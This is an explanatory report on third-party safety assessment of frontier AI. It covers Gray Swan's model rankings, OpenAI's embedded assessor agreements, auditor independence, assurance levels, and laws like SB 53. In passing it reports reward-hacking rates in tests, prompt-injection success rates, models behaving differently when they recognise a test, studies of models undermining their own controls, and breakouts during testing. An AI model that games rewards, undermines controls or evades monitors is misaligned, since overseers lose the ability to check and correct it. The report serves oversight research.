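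Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to test how often models cheat by reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Google did best on a different measure, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

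Chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large, but they can have several causes. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line of models and GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's flagship, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much care each company takes. A model that recognises a test may also cheat less in it. The test also has only 25 scenarios. Gray Swan evidently ran each one many times, since 0.8% of 25 is less than one, but repeating a scenario gives no information about situations the test leaves out.

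Gray Swan has also developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Nvidia's poor score on hidden instructions suggests that Gray Swan didn't treat it leniently there. Readers would still want to know which of the tracker's tests Nvidia helped design, because a developer can prepare its models for a test it knows well. Such a tracker can't cover models that companies use only internally.

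### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

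| Assessor | Subject | Agreed access and time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures its own monitors missed | Versions of the model from that run, with its training, test and monitoring records |
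| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks, with selected models, tests, results and safety documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own tools |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards such subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. If a redaction weakens a conclusion, Apollo can explain how.

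Under a further rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell the assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so, so readers at least know that something is missing.

OpenAI also chooses the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This could greatly affect what Apollo learns. If 20 of 100 employees know about a problem and the assessors interview ten at random, there is about a 10% chance that none of the ten knows about it. If the company picks the ten, that chance can be anything up to 100%.

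The other agreements are narrower still. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work covers less than METR had proposed, and the two had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring. Zvi reports that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders are least able to get those results any other way. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of follow-up work in early 2027, partly on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Zvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

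Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has too much control over what the assessors see. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Zvi welcomes the agreements but also concludes that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but they also know what an employee can normally see.

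Some limits on scope are reasonable, because six people can't examine everything a large company does in four months, and a narrow question can get a firm answer. Even reviewers with employee-level access can have too much material to examine. When two METR researchers and a colleague from another organisation investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

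Readers may mistake a finding about an agreed sample for a finding about the company. OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed models, periods and questions, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) explains. If Apollo sees no subversion in the periods it studied, that is weak evidence about other periods unless the studied periods were typical or someone other than OpenAI chose them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported in December that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

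Findings from outside assessments won't support a ranking of companies. Anthropic has begun giving METR broader access, and an assessor who can see more tends to find more problems. Until assessors have the same access at each company, a company that gives them more may look more dangerous than the others.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small and could come to depend on the companies they assess. Staff may hold shares in an AI company they used to work for, or hope to work for one later. Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions in consulting fees from the company.

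Even honest assessors can produce a biased record if the company chooses which assessor to use. Suppose five assessors each have an independent 30% chance of missing a serious fault. A company that hired all five and could choose which report to publish would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of getting at least one that missed the fault. The same selection effect occurs when a company runs five tests and publishes only a clean one.

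*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies selected. This is nearly true for unreleased models but overstated in general, given the work of universities and Gray Swan. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund assessors.

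Outside funding doesn't remove every suspicion of bias. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have funded much research on AI risk. An evaluator with strong views about that risk might try harder to find failures. This would affect a comparison mainly if the evaluator tried harder with one company's models than with another's. Using the same registered protocol for all the models would provide some protection.

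OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a way to settle disputes. OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay protects users when the finding is a security hole that an attacker could exploit. But the model available at publication then differs from the one the assessor tested, so the report needs to give the failure rate before the fix and the rate from a retest after it.

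### Levels of assurance

A statement that outsiders have checked a model can mean three days of testing or months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence a check deserves.

At AAL-1, the assessor relies heavily on what the company provides, and the findings mainly concern a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best current practice in AI and want it to become the minimum for frontier developers. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, the assessor uses more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines the organisation as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible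 yet.

The AAL framework came out in January 2026, before OpenAI's embedded assessments. Those assessments include some features of AAL-2, such as access to training records, but their scope is too narrow for AAL-2, which covers the whole organisation.

The proposal also asks that auditors be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the company's. It calls for standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. Each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire when they change, so that nobody cites an audit of one model version as evidence about the next. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

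Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they could benefit if audits became routine. The paper also proposes a body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, which would constrain those organisations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

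### What companies do with the findings

An outside assessment improves safety only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies act on such assessments. Its four authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a safety hazard.

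Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

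The 86% may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company might fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. Some findings may also have come from confounded tests, and a company that looked into one of those might rightly have changed nothing, though it could still have published its reasons.

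If a company doesn't respond publicly, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed a reported problem or ignored it, or whether a later model's better score reflects a real improvement or a different test. The company could settle both questions by rerunning the original test on the repaired model and publishing the result. The Belfer paper recommends formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those for food, drugs, transport and finance.

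### Disclosure and audit laws

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it.

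The law also covers some internal activity. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within a day if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. However, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A breakout during testing that hurts nobody may therefore fall outside this category, so the law might not have covered many of the 80 or so incidents that California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

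*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they know most about the technology, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The report says that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which illustrates how small the pool of experts is.

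SB 53 can make selective reporting harder, because a developer must publish its assessments of catastrophic risk, flattering or not. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk. But it doesn't require two developers to use the same tests, or one developer to test its old and new models in the same way, so developers could comply fully and still publish figures that can't be compared.

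New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and Illinois will also require companies to undergo audits from 2028. If auditors measure each company only against its own framework, they can confirm that it ran the tests it promised. To judge whether a new model is safer than the last, they would also need the protocols for both models and the authority to repeat a test.
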